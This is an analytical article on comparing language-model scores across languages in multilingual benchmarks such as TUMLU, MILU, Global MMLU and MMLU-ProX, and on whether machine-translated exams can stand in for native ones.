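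INCLUDE (Romanou et al.) also compares GPT-4o's scores on regional and world history exams within each language, using 11,148 questions. The model did better in world history in every language except Telugu. In a single language, this could just mean that the regional exam was harder. The same result in almost every language is better evidence that GPT-4o is weaker in regional history, although regional exams may also be harder across languages because schools expect more detail about their own country's past.

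### TUMLU

Isbarov and colleagues argue that INCLUDE's questions differ too much in subject and level from one language to another for scores to be compared directly. Their own benchmark, TUMLU, is more uniform because its languages are related and all its questions come from middle- and high-school subjects. They tested models on a smaller version with up to 100 manually checked questions per subject. Even so, they warn that comparing scores across languages is difficult.

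The table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, with the last row averaged from the published subject results:

| | Kazakh | Turkish | Uzbek |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven subjects | 83.0% | 84.9% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics | 96% | 77% | 70% |
| The other six subjects | 80.8% | 86.2% | 68.3% |

The Kazakh mathematics questions cover only middle-school topics, while the Turkish and Uzbek ones imitate university entrance exams. Claude's much higher mathematics score in Kazakh than in Turkish therefore doesn't show that it is better at mathematics in Kazakh. Its overall score is 2 points higher in Turkish than in Kazakh, and leaving out mathematics widens the gap to 5 points. Isbarov and colleagues noticed this difference in difficulty because it was so obvious, and they expect others to be harder to find.

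Claude also scored 81.0% in Crimean Tatar, 12 points higher than in Uzbek, which has far more speakers. Harder Uzbek questions may explain much of this gap. The Crimean Tatar score is also weak evidence of how well models write the language. Isbarov and colleagues checked models' replies with an automatic language detector, which classified only a small part of the text as Crimean Tatar. Most replies mixed the language with Turkish.

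The questions also differed in quality. Students and teachers wrote the Azerbaijani questions, and about 10% of a sample from the full collection were invalid or had wrong answers. Checking the smaller version by hand should have removed most such errors from the test results, but it did not make the exams equally hard.

A model's rank can also change between languages for technical reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro came third of 12 models in Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Uzbek but tenth in Turkish, where it scored 59.1%. With chain-of-thought prompting, its Turkish score rose to 75.0%. Yüksel and colleagues found that the same model answered the solved examples in the prompt instead of the actual questions, and something similar probably happened here.

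### MILU

Verma and colleagues wanted at least 100 questions per subject in each language. Where they had too few, they took English questions about the subject and had GPT-4o translate them. This made the mix of subjects more even, but it created another difference:

| Language | Questions | Translated from English | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14,837 | 1% | 78.6% |
| Bengali | 6,638 | 24% | 77.6% |
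| Odia | 4,525 | 69% | 70.1% |
| Punjabi | 4,099 | 83% | 73.8% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that models do better in languages with more available text, such as Hindi and Bengali. This is plausible, but comparing Hindi with Punjabi in MILU also largely means comparing original questions with translated ones. GPT-4o did the translation, which could have introduced errors or made the questions easier for that model. The paper lists the translated questions among its limitations but does not mention that exams may be harder in some languages.

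Each translated question has an English original, so researchers could also compare a model's answers to the two versions instead of comparing its total scores.

MILU also shows a lead that exists in only one language. The base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B scored almost the same on the English questions (74.6% and 74.8%), but in Odia, Llama scored 57.5% and Gemma 44.9%. Verma and colleagues tested both models in the same way, with five solved examples.

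Harder Odia questions would lower both scores, but they would not create a gap between equally able models. Differences in how well the questions separate strong models from weak ones would not create one either. The two models must therefore have differed in something the Odia questions required. That was most likely knowledge of the language, though Llama could also have been stronger on the topics in the Odia exams. The result does not show how much worse either model was in Odia than in English.

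### EuraGovExam

Kim and colleagues used an even stricter format. They gave each model a scanned image of a question, with no separate text, and asked for the answer in a fixed form. The 28 models averaged 57% on questions from Taiwan, 52% for the European Union, 42% for South Korea, 38% for India and 35% for Japan. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the variation to scripts and page layouts. Japanese questions, for example, may mix several scripts and run vertically.

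The details of the results make a single explanation less convincing:

| Model | Taiwan | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 87.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 31.3% | 66.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored lowest on the Indian questions and much higher on the Japanese ones, although Kim and colleagues describe the order of the regions as consistent across all 28 models. The low Japanese average comes partly from weaker models and partly from results like Gemini 3 Pro's.

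Gemini 3 Pro matched the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Taiwanese questions but trailed it by 56 points on the Japanese ones. Gemini 3 Pro may often have reached the length limit, which is the same for every model, or used the wrong format. The scoring program marks a reply wrong if it lacks the required final line. Kim and colleagues do not report testing this explanation. The difficulty of the Japanese exam cannot explain the gap, because both models took it, and vertical text is not a very convincing explanation, since the older model read the same pages well.

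The exams also differ. The European Union questions are official samples, because the real exams are not usually public, while most of the others come from past papers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the regions differ in difficulty and mix of subjects, and that proving an effect of script would require a controlled experiment. They suggest giving models the text of each question along with the image, or translating the questions into English.

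All 28 models failed the same 50 questions, 30 of which came from India. Kim and colleagues suggest complex scripts, dense tables and technical symbols as reasons. Some of the questions may also have wrong answer keys, so that models that answered correctly were marked wrong.

### OpenAI's caveat about IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The company worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote the questions and the criteria for a good answer. Models answer in their own words, and another model checks the answers against those criteria.

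OpenAI warns that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard", because the questions differ between languages. The same warning applies to the multiple-choice collections. Even when native experts write the questions carefully, a Tamil score is not comparable with a Bengali one. OpenAI instead plans to use IndQA to measure how a family of models improves over time, which avoids the problem because every version answers the same questions.

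But OpenAI's selection of questions also complicates that use. It tested every question on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some on GPT-5 as well, and kept those that most of these models failed. OpenAI says this could put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. The selection also makes progress since GPT-4o look larger than it was, because it removed many questions that GPT-4o could already answer. Comparisons between models released after the selection do not have this problem.

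## Experiments that ask the same questions in several languages

A language ranking needs questions that stay the same while the language changes. If a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly in English and 70% of the same questions in Korean, the gap cannot come from a harder syllabus or a different mix of subjects. In terms of the Rasch model, the model has abilities a₁ and a₂ in the two languages, and the two versions of the questions have difficulties b₁ and b₂. Its results then differ by

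(a₁ − b₁) − (a₂ − b₂) = (a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂).

The gap measures a difference in ability only if translation leaves difficulty unchanged (b₁ = b₂). Dhar and colleagues found shifts in single questions, so this assumption is safer for large sets than for small ones.

The direction of translation also affects the measured gap between languages. Most experiments start from English questions, so translation errors lower the score in the other language and exaggerate the advantage of English. Errors in translating a native exam into English lower the English score instead. Suppose a model is truly 3 points better in English and translation lowers its score by 2 points in either direction. Its English score will be 5 points higher on a test translated from English, but only 1 point higher on a native exam translated into English.

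### An Iranian exam in Persian and English

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) compared models on the same questions in the original language and in English. They used 433 multiple-choice questions from the 2024 and 2025 national entrance exams in electrical and computer engineering, after dropping seven with ambiguous wording or figures. One author translated the questions into English, and the other checked every translation. Both versions contain the same formulas. In October 2025, they gave every question to four models in both languages, with reasoning turned on.

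| Model | English | Persian | Right only in English | Right only in Persian | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 34 | 28 | 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 30 | 29 | 0.2 (−3.3 to 3.7) |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 48 | 37 | 2.5 (−1.6 to 6.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 37 | 38 | −0.2 (−4.2 to 3.7) |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. For every model except Grok 4, a further test ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. A test of this size could easily miss a true gap of 2 or 3 points, especially since only 196 of the questions can contribute to a gap. All the models answered 209 of the others correctly in both languages and 28 in neither.

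An earlier study of Iranian master's-level questions found most models more accurate in English. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad suggest that newer models have better multilingual training, and that shared formulas and technical vocabulary also help. Engineering is therefore a favourable case. A Persian literature exam would have much less in common with English, so the result is weak evidence about Persian in general.

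Individual answers were less stable than the totals. Between 14% and 20% of the questions, depending on the model, went from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the language changed. The paper warns that a user may get a different answer by asking in another language. But each test was run only once, and a model can also change its answer when asked twice in the same language. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 40% of the questions right, and answers the rest the same way every time, two runs in Persian would differ on about 17% of all questions. A second Persian run would have shown how many of the changes came from the language.

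The paper checks the translation by looking for questions that at least three of the four models got right in the same language and wrong in the other. It found only five, which suggests that few questions changed much in translation. This check would miss a small change that affected every question.

A more serious problem is that the study used the models through the website Perplexity without turning off its web search. The exams and answer keys were already public, so a model that looked up the answers could score equally well in both languages even if it understood Persian less well. The paper treats the scores as upper limits on what the models could do unaided, but web search may also have hidden a language gap.

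### School questions with official translations

Few research teams have the resources to translate questions as carefully as the organisers of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The organisers check in advance whether a question will translate well and reconcile differences between versions. For *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) collected 25 of PISA's multiple-choice questions, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, in 43 languages. They asked each question five times in each language.

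At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6%. GPT-5.1 scored 96.8% in English and 90.4% in Bulgarian, Greek and Spanish, its three worst languages. Spanish is one of the most widely written languages, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to explain its low score there. The test has only 25 questions, so each is worth 4 points, and the gap between English and Spanish is less than two questions. One awkward phrase could account for much of that gap, because each question was asked five times with the same wording.

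Sapenov and Savelka also made a second version of every question with Google Translate. GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points higher on these versions, and Claude scored 0.8 points higher. Sapenov and Savelka conclude that machine translation may often be good enough for tests of reasoning. That seems reasonable for short school questions in languages that Google Translate handles well. But the models answered 99% of the easiest questions correctly in both versions, so those questions are unlikely to reveal a bad translation.

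### Changing only the alphabet or the instructions

Changing the alphabet alters less than translation does. Several Turkic languages have more than one script, and a program can convert text between them with almost no errors. The words and the subject matter stay the same. Isbarov and colleagues used this to test models on questions from TUMLU, their collection of exams in Turkic languages, in two scripts:

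| Language | Scripts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean Tatar | Latin / Cyrillic | 80.0% / 66.1% | 61.8% / 47.6% | 49.8% / 43.5% |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic / Latin | 82.7% / 78.0% | 64.3% / 54.1% | 58.5% / 46.3% |
| Uyghur | Arabic / Latin | 70.8% / 64.5% | 56.1% / 53.4% | 42.2% / 36.0% |
| Uzbek | Latin / Cyrillic | 68.6% / 67.9% | 50.4% / 51.1% | 36.9% / 39.4% |

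The models usually did better in the script with more text on the web. FineWeb2, a public collection of web text, has 21 million words of Crimean Tatar in Latin script and 2 million in Cyrillic. For Kazakh, it has 1.8 billion words in Cyrillic and none in Latin. The script made little difference for Uzbek, which has about 600 million words in Latin and 500 million in Cyrillic. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception on the Uyghur questions, scoring 41% in Latin script and 28%, barely above chance, in Arabic script, even though almost all Uyghur text is in Arabic script.

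The Kazakh results are good evidence that a model can lose 5 to 12 points when only the script of the questions changes. Along with the lower scores, the models' own writing changed. An automatic detector easily recognised their replies to Cyrillic questions as Kazakh but often confused their replies to Latin-script questions with Tatar.

Researchers can also translate only the instructions, not the questions. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* kept its questions in Korean but also gave English instructions to some reasoning models that had done worse with Korean ones. On KMMLU-Pro, DeepSeek R1 scored 71.3% with English instructions and 70.6% with Korean ones, and QwQ 32B scored 4 points lower with Korean instructions. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 68.1% to 57.2%, and Llama 4 Scout from 58.1% to 28.7%.

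The team found that the Llama 4 models ignored the requested answer format and ended with a fixed English phrase, so the scoring program probably missed many of their answers. Scout's drop of about half in Korean law with Korean instructions therefore does not mean that it knew less law. The comparison also covers only models that did better with English instructions on average across the two Korean tests, so it cannot show how often Korean instructions lower scores or whether they raise them for other models.

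In tests that use parallel questions, researchers often translate the instructions as well as the questions, so part of a gap in scores between languages may come from the instructions.

### Two languages in Kazakhstan

The Kazakh and Russian questions in *KazMMLU* (Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) do not seem to be parallel, although Kazakhstan looks ideal for a paired experiment because its schools teach in both languages. *KazMMLU* collected the two sets separately, with 10,969 questions in Kazakh and 12,031 in Russian from the country's exams, textbooks and practice websites, and does not describe either set as a translation of the other. All the university questions are in Russian, which dominates higher education in fields such as law and medicine.

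Togmanov and colleagues therefore compared the languages on high-school questions only. GPT-4o had the best score in Kazakh, 76.9%, and DeepSeek-V3 had the best in Russian, 81.8%. The paper describes the models' advantage in Russian as slight in its results and large in its conclusion. The gap could come from easier Russian questions or a different mix of subjects.

The change of leader is more informative, because harder questions alone would not cause it. But a different mix of subjects could cause it. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o led DeepSeek-V3 by 12 points in language subjects, while DeepSeek led by 9 points in STEM. On a set split evenly between the two, GPT-4o would lead 71.6% to 70.0%. If language subjects made up a tenth of the set, DeepSeek would lead 77.0% to 70.1%.

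The team already employed annotators fluent in both languages, so it could have translated a few hundred questions in each direction to measure the effect of language.

### MMLU in 42 languages

Most large sets of parallel questions come from MMLU. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) combines versions of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions in English and 41 other languages. Professionals translated or corrected 14 of the translations, volunteers worked on 11, and 16 are unedited output from Google Translate. The volunteers changed an average of 362 questions per language, so most of the text in those 11 languages apparently still comes from Google.

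Singh and colleagues also measured how much of MMLU depends on a particular culture or place. They drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators read them in English. The annotators judged whether a correct answer required any of the following:

- cultural knowledge, such as the customs, beliefs or art of a group
- geographic knowledge about a particular region
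- knowledge of an English dialect, such as the American expression "Mom & Pop" for a small family business

In an earlier version of the paper, Singh and colleagues explain that at least three people judged each question, and a label applied if half or more of them chose it. By this rule, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Most of these needed geographic knowledge, and only about 2% needed dialect knowledge. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, and nearly three-quarters of the Western ones concerned the United States.

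The 28% is an average over subjects rather than the share of all MMLU questions, because the sample took as many questions from small subjects as from large ones. The culturally sensitive category is also broad. It includes every sampled question in the moral scenarios subject, because the instructions ask about moral standards in the US. A model could answer many of those questions without knowing anything about America.

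Sixty-eight percent of the humanities questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% of the STEM questions. On MMLU translated into Korean, a model's physics score is therefore some evidence of its ability to do physics in Korean, but its humanities score partly measures its knowledge of America.

### How much the cultural labels change a ranking

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions, then separately on those with and without cultural content. On the culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, by a total of 7.3 positions. On the remaining questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by a total of 3.7 positions.

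The 7.3 positions are a total for all 14 models, or about half a place per model. In French, one of the more sensitive languages, Qwen2.5 7B moved the most, falling three places.

The difference between the two kinds of question also comes partly from how the comparison is set up. Questions without cultural content make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The culturally sensitive set is less than half as large, so chance affects its ranking more.

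The two sets of questions also differ in their mix of subjects, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. STEM makes up 45% of the questions without cultural content and 3% of the culturally sensitive ones. Qwen2.5 7B fell three places in the ranking on the culturally sensitive questions even in Chinese, probably one of its strongest languages, but that may be because it is better at mathematics than at history. Some models also changed rank in English, where translation played no part.

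The results say more about language than about culture. Singh and colleagues measured how widely scores varied between languages, and the standard deviation depended mainly on how much text the languages have:

| Languages | Without cultural content | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| With much text | 3.2 points | 3.9 points |
| With a moderate amount | 3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| With little text | 6.4 points | 6.8 points |

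Moving from languages with a lot of text to those with little nearly doubled the variation, whereas cultural content added about a point at most. Some of the variation in the languages with little text may come from the translations, because quality probably varies most where professionals did the least work. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to Global MMLU, arguing that its mixture of professionals, volunteers and Google Translate makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects the model or the translation.

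### MMLU-ProX

Xuan and colleagues started from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and produced the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated each question, criticised its own translation and revised it. A different model then looked for serious discrepancies, which people corrected. In 15 languages, two professional translators also rated a sample of 280 questions. The project cost almost $80,000, including the tests.

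The table gives some of the published results, with five solved examples and chain-of-thought prompting:

| Language | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-235B, thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.5% | 79.8% | 80.7% | 59.9% |
| Spanish | 80.2% | 77.8% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Hindi | 77.5% | 74.5% | 78.7% | 62.3% |
| Korean | 76.7% | 75.4% | 78.3% | 57.9% |
| Swahili | 75.0% | 71.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% |
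| Yoruba | 57.0% | 53.4% | 49.3% | 44.3% |
| Wolof | 58.6% | 43.2% | 36.9% | 24.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored only 2 or 3 points lower in Hindi or Korean than in English. In Wolof, a West African language, DeepSeek-R1 scored 21 points lower than in English, GPT-4.1 37 points lower and Qwen3 44 points lower. There were enough questions to keep sampling error below one point either way.

Poor translation could explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it. Translators gave the Wolof questions an average of 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.9 for the Korean ones. If every serious translation error reduced Qwen3 to random guessing, which scores 10% with ten options, 62% of the Wolof questions would need such an error to account for its whole loss. An average accuracy rating above 4 would be very surprising with that many serious errors.

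The difference between models is even better evidence. On the same text, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored within about a point of each other in English but 22 points apart in Wolof. Bad translations would have hurt both models, so DeepSeek-R1 was evidently much better at answering in Wolof, although some of Qwen3's replies may also have failed for technical reasons.

Technical faults clearly affected other scores. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.6% in Serbian, a gap that better knowledge of Serbian can't plausibly explain. InternLM3-8B scored 0.0% in Czech, where random guessing would give 10%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 62.0% in Russian but 73.3% in the closely related Ukrainian. The Russian version seems to have had a problem, because Russian scores also changed sharply with the prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt changed GPT-4.1's Russian score by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 43,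 but changed their Chinese scores by less than 2.

Parallel questions remove differences in exam difficulty but not faults in prompting and scoring. When a gap appears in only one model and one language, researchers should read the model's replies before calling it a gap in ability. The low scores in Yoruba and Wolof are more convincing evidence of a gap in ability because they appear for every model in the table.

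The models in these results date from 2025 or earlier. *XLGoBench* (2026) tests newer ones, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, on algorithmic tasks that a program can generate in English and six other languages. The tasks need no knowledge of any country. The models scored close to 100% on the simplest tasks in every language. Gaps between languages appeared only as the tasks became more complex, and they were largest for Tamil and Telugu.

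To check for translation errors, XLGoBench translated the weakest versions back into English and compared the results with those for the original English. If the translation from English had lost the meaning, the models should have failed on the back-translated versions too. XLGoBench concluded that translation errors did not cause the gaps. The results also help explain why the PISA questions showed so little difference between languages, since an easy test can hide gaps that appear on a harder one.

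### Errors that come with translation

Translation errors can make a question impossible to answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from versions of MMLU in European languages. In one question, the Slovenian translation gives two options, "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", the same wording. In a history question, the French translation moves the years 600 to 1450 to before the common era. In a law question, the Danish translation changes a plot of 200 acres to 200 hectares halfway through, which makes it about two and a half times as large.

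Translation errors can also make a question easier. When a program translates a question and its options separately into a language with grammatical gender, the question may call for a feminine noun when only one option is feminine, so a model can pick the right answer from the grammar alone. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes this problem and reports errors from separate translation in Global MMLU.

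Human translators make such mistakes too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that people translated from English. One problem gives a discount on every second glass, but the German version gives it on every additional glass, which changes the answer. Another translation replaces Tuesday with Thursday. Such errors accounted for a significant part of the models' wrong answers, and programs that misread the models' answers added further errors.

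Such translation errors, like wrong answer keys, matter most for models with high scores. If translation makes the answer key wrong for 3% of the questions in a language, a model that would otherwise score 98% drops to about 95%, and more than half of its apparent errors come from the translation.

Models can help find these questions. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) asked models the same questions repeatedly and averaged their answers to reduce random variation. It then inspected some of the questions whose averaged answers still differed between languages, and found translation errors. In one set based on MMLU, "wrong", in the sense of "false", had been translated as a word closer to "bad".

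A translated test can also favour models trained on translated text. *Gold vs. Translation* cites research in which such models adapted to the odd phrasing of their training data and scored higher on tests with the same features. For regional models such as Jais 3, whose developers used a lot of translated and synthetic Arabic, a good score on translated questions might partly reflect familiarity with translated Arabic.

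### Choosing between parallel and native questions

Even a perfect translation of MMLU keeps its American content, but researchers can use Singh and colleagues' labels to leave out the culturally sensitive questions. This makes the comparison between languages cleaner but also narrows the test, with almost half of the remaining questions in STEM.

They could also take questions from several countries and translate all of them into every language. With 500 questions each from Iran, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, each country would supply a quarter of the test. Comparing a model's results on the same Korean law questions in Persian and in Korean would help separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of Persian. This would be expensive, because each language would need translators who understand four legal systems well enough to avoid errors such as changing acres to hectares.

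Until someone builds such a test, the choice of benchmark depends on what the user needs to know. A developer who wants to know whether a model reasons as well in Yoruba as in English needs parallel questions. For that purpose, DeepSeek-R1's 22-point drop on MMLU-ProX is much better evidence than a comparison of two national exams. But a law firm in Lagos would learn almost nothing from MMLU-ProX about whether the model knows Nigerian law, even if the Yoruba translation were perfect.

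## Statistical tests of whether a translated exam can replace a native one

Many languages have a machine translation of MMLU but no large native exam benchmark. Developers working in these languages have to decide whether the translated score is good enough or they should pay for a native test. This depends on proxy validity, which is how well scores on a translated benchmark can stand in for scores on a native one. The two tests can have entirely different questions, as long as they lead to the same conclusions about models.

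### Seven native tests and their translated counterparts

*Gold vs. Translation*, from October 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure this. It tested 29 open models, from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, on seven native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It paired each native test with about 2,800 MMLU questions machine-translated into the same language with DeepL.

Skolprov consists of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams. Exam-ET comes from Estonian school exams, NRK-Quiz from Norway's public broadcaster, and the Danish test from official citizenship and residence exams. Two more sets come from INCLUDE. SwedishFacts asks about Swedish public figures and sports events, and it is the only one of the seven in which models write their own answers.

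The team compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Suppose the native test ranks four models A, B, C, D and the translated test ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The team used a version that adjusts for ties.

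| Native test | Language | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Tau | Models shared in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 |
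| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 |

The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means the two tests rank roughly 22 of those pairs in opposite order, and a tau of 0.51 means they do so for roughly 100.

The share of culturally sensitive questions, which GPT-5.2 estimated using Global MMLU's labels, does not predict agreement very well. The Norwegian quiz has a tau of 0.85 even though 86% of its questions are culturally sensitive, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE has a tau of 0.72 with only 17%. The Estonian set is very small, so sampling error probably explains some of its lower agreement.

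Even a high tau does not guarantee agreement about the best models. The same five models rank highest on Skolprov and the Swedish MMLU, but the two top threes have only one model in common, the smallest overlap possible when both come from the same five. None of the seven pairings had the same top three on both tests.

### Why agreement in rank is not enough

Strong models do well on almost any test, so two tests can rank a varied group of models similarly even if they measure different things. The 29 models fall into four size groups of seven or eight, and 315 of the 406 pairs consist of models from different groups. If models in a larger size group always beat those in a smaller one on both tests, but the rankings within each group were unrelated, tau would still be 315/406, or 0.78. Real size groups overlap, so the true baseline is lower, but a tau of 0.8 is still weaker evidence than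 it seems that the tests measure the same thing.

In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) trained versions of two small models and tested them on medical questions translated from English, then on two sets of native questions from the Swedish licensing test for physicians who trained outside Europe. Eight versions trained on worked solutions scored between 14.5% and 52.0% on the translated questions. Their order was almost the same on both native sets, with a Spearman correlation (another measure of rank agreement) of 0.98.

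Eight other versions, which were untrained or had learned only from correct answers, scored between 21% and 31% on the translated questions, not far above chance. These scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their scores on the larger native set, but 0.02 with those on the smaller one, which has 159 questions. The translated questions therefore looked like an excellent proxy or a useless one depending on which models were tested, because sampling error largely determines the ranking of models that barely differ in ability.

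### What the translated score adds

To separate the value of the translated score from general strength, the *Gold vs. Translation* team fitted two regressions for each pairing:

native score = a + b₁ × log(model size) + b₂ × reading score

native score = a + b₁ × log(model size) + b₂ × reading score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

The reading score comes from Belebele, a test of multiple-choice questions about short passages in the target language. The coefficient b₃ compares models of the same size and reading score. For Skolprov it is 1.06, so if two such models differ by 10 points on the Swedish MMLU, the regression predicts a difference of about 10.6 points on Skolprov. For SwedishFacts, the predicted difference is only 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 3.3.

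The team also measured how much adding the translated score increased R², the share of the variation in native scores that a regression explains. On Skolprov, size and reading score explain 0.856 of the variation, and the translated score explains another 0.128, or 89% of the remaining 0.144.

| Native test | R² from size and reading score | Added by translated score | Share of the remainder | Verdict |
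|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish tests | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | Null |

The share of the remaining variance explained is easier to compare across tests than the added R². SwedishFacts has a larger added R² than Exam-ET (0.035 against 0.024), but only because size and reading score left much more of the variance in its scores unexplained.

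A pairing counts as "robust" if the translated score added significantly to the prediction, the 95% interval for b₃ excluded zero, and b₃ stayed positive and significant when the team left out each of the 17 model families in turn. It counts as "marginal" if it was significant with all 29 models but failed one of the other conditions. The Danish result lost significance when any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families was left out, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost it without Qwen. SwedishFacts was not significant with all the models or with any family left out.

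These results show what the translated test adds to model size and reading score, not how well a developer can predict the native score. Together, the three predictors explain 96% of the variation on the Danish tests, about as much as on the Lithuanian exams. The Danish result is weaker because size and reading score already explain 95%, so the translated test can add little.

Size is a crude measure of strength, since a new 27-billion-parameter model can beat an older one with 70 billion. The translated score might therefore add information only because it measures general ability better than size does. To test this, the team also controlled for each model's score on the same MMLU questions in English. The translated score still added significantly in six of the seven pairings.

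For Skolprov, adding the English score raised R² only from 0.856 to 0.882, and then adding the Swedish translation raised it to 0.987. A developer interested in Swedish exams would therefore learn much more from a translated MMLU than from the English original.

### Why SwedishFacts is different

The team suggests that translated tests work best when their content overlaps with the native exam's. This would explain the strong result for Skolprov, since 62% of its questions come from health-care licensing exams and another 23% from a mathematics and physics test. SwedishFacts has very little in common with MMLU. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025) gives the example of a question about which brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan race (Husqvarna).

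But SwedishFacts is also the only open-ended test, and its scoring has problems that multiple-choice tests do not. Kunz used recall, which checks how much of the correct answer appears in the model's reply. Llama-3-8B earned the point for calling Sven-Göran Eriksson a football coach, although it got several of his teams wrong. Gemma-3-27B scored 25% by recall but 0% when the whole reply had to match. If some of the 29 models wrote longer replies or did not follow the requested format, their SwedishFacts ranking could differ from their MMLU ranking for reasons unrelated to what they know about Sweden.

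The questions are also very hard, and none of the nine models in Kunz's tests answered more than a quarter of them correctly. In the 29-model study, the published coefficients and R² values imply that scores on SwedishFacts varied only about a quarter as much as scores on Skolprov. Relative to that narrow range, the estimated effect of the translated score is about half as large as for Skolprov, but much less certain. The null result therefore does not show that the translated score is useless for predicting SwedishFacts. When the English score was also controlled for, the interval for b₃ was slightly above zero, although the usual test still found no significant effect.

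The Danish tests suggest that local content alone does not explain the SwedishFacts result. Almost all their questions are culturally sensitive too, but the tests are multiple-choice and have a tau of 0.82. A multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help separate the effects of content and format.

### Local questions in 31 languages

Another way to separate them is to keep the format the same and change only the content. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions about local topics in each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages. Human translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. In both sets, models must write a short answer that exactly matches an accepted one.

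Using the translated questions instead of the local ones did not change the ranking of the 11 models. This supports the idea that format contributed to the weak SwedishFacts result. But the ranking uses averages over many languages, so models could have changed places on the Swedish questions without changing the overall ranking. The exact match is also partly luck, because the top three models averaged within half a point of each other on the local questions.

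Scores for individual languages changed much more. Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored up to 22 points higher on one set or up to 14 points higher on the other. The ranking of languages from easiest to hardest also changed. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, so a developer could have chosen different languages to improve depending on the test.

The local questions could also have led to the wrong choice, because they may be easier in some languages than in others. Tagalog had the second-highest average score, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex. The 22-point difference may therefore reflect question difficulty as well as local knowledge.

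### Medicine and law

*From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* compares four models' scores on native and translated questions in medicine, accounting and law. The native questions come from KMMLU-Pro, and the translated ones come from the Korean part of MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU. The scores on the two tests were close in medicine but far apart in law, where the MMMLU questions mostly reflect American standards. This is consistent with the idea that scores match more closely when the tests cover similar content.

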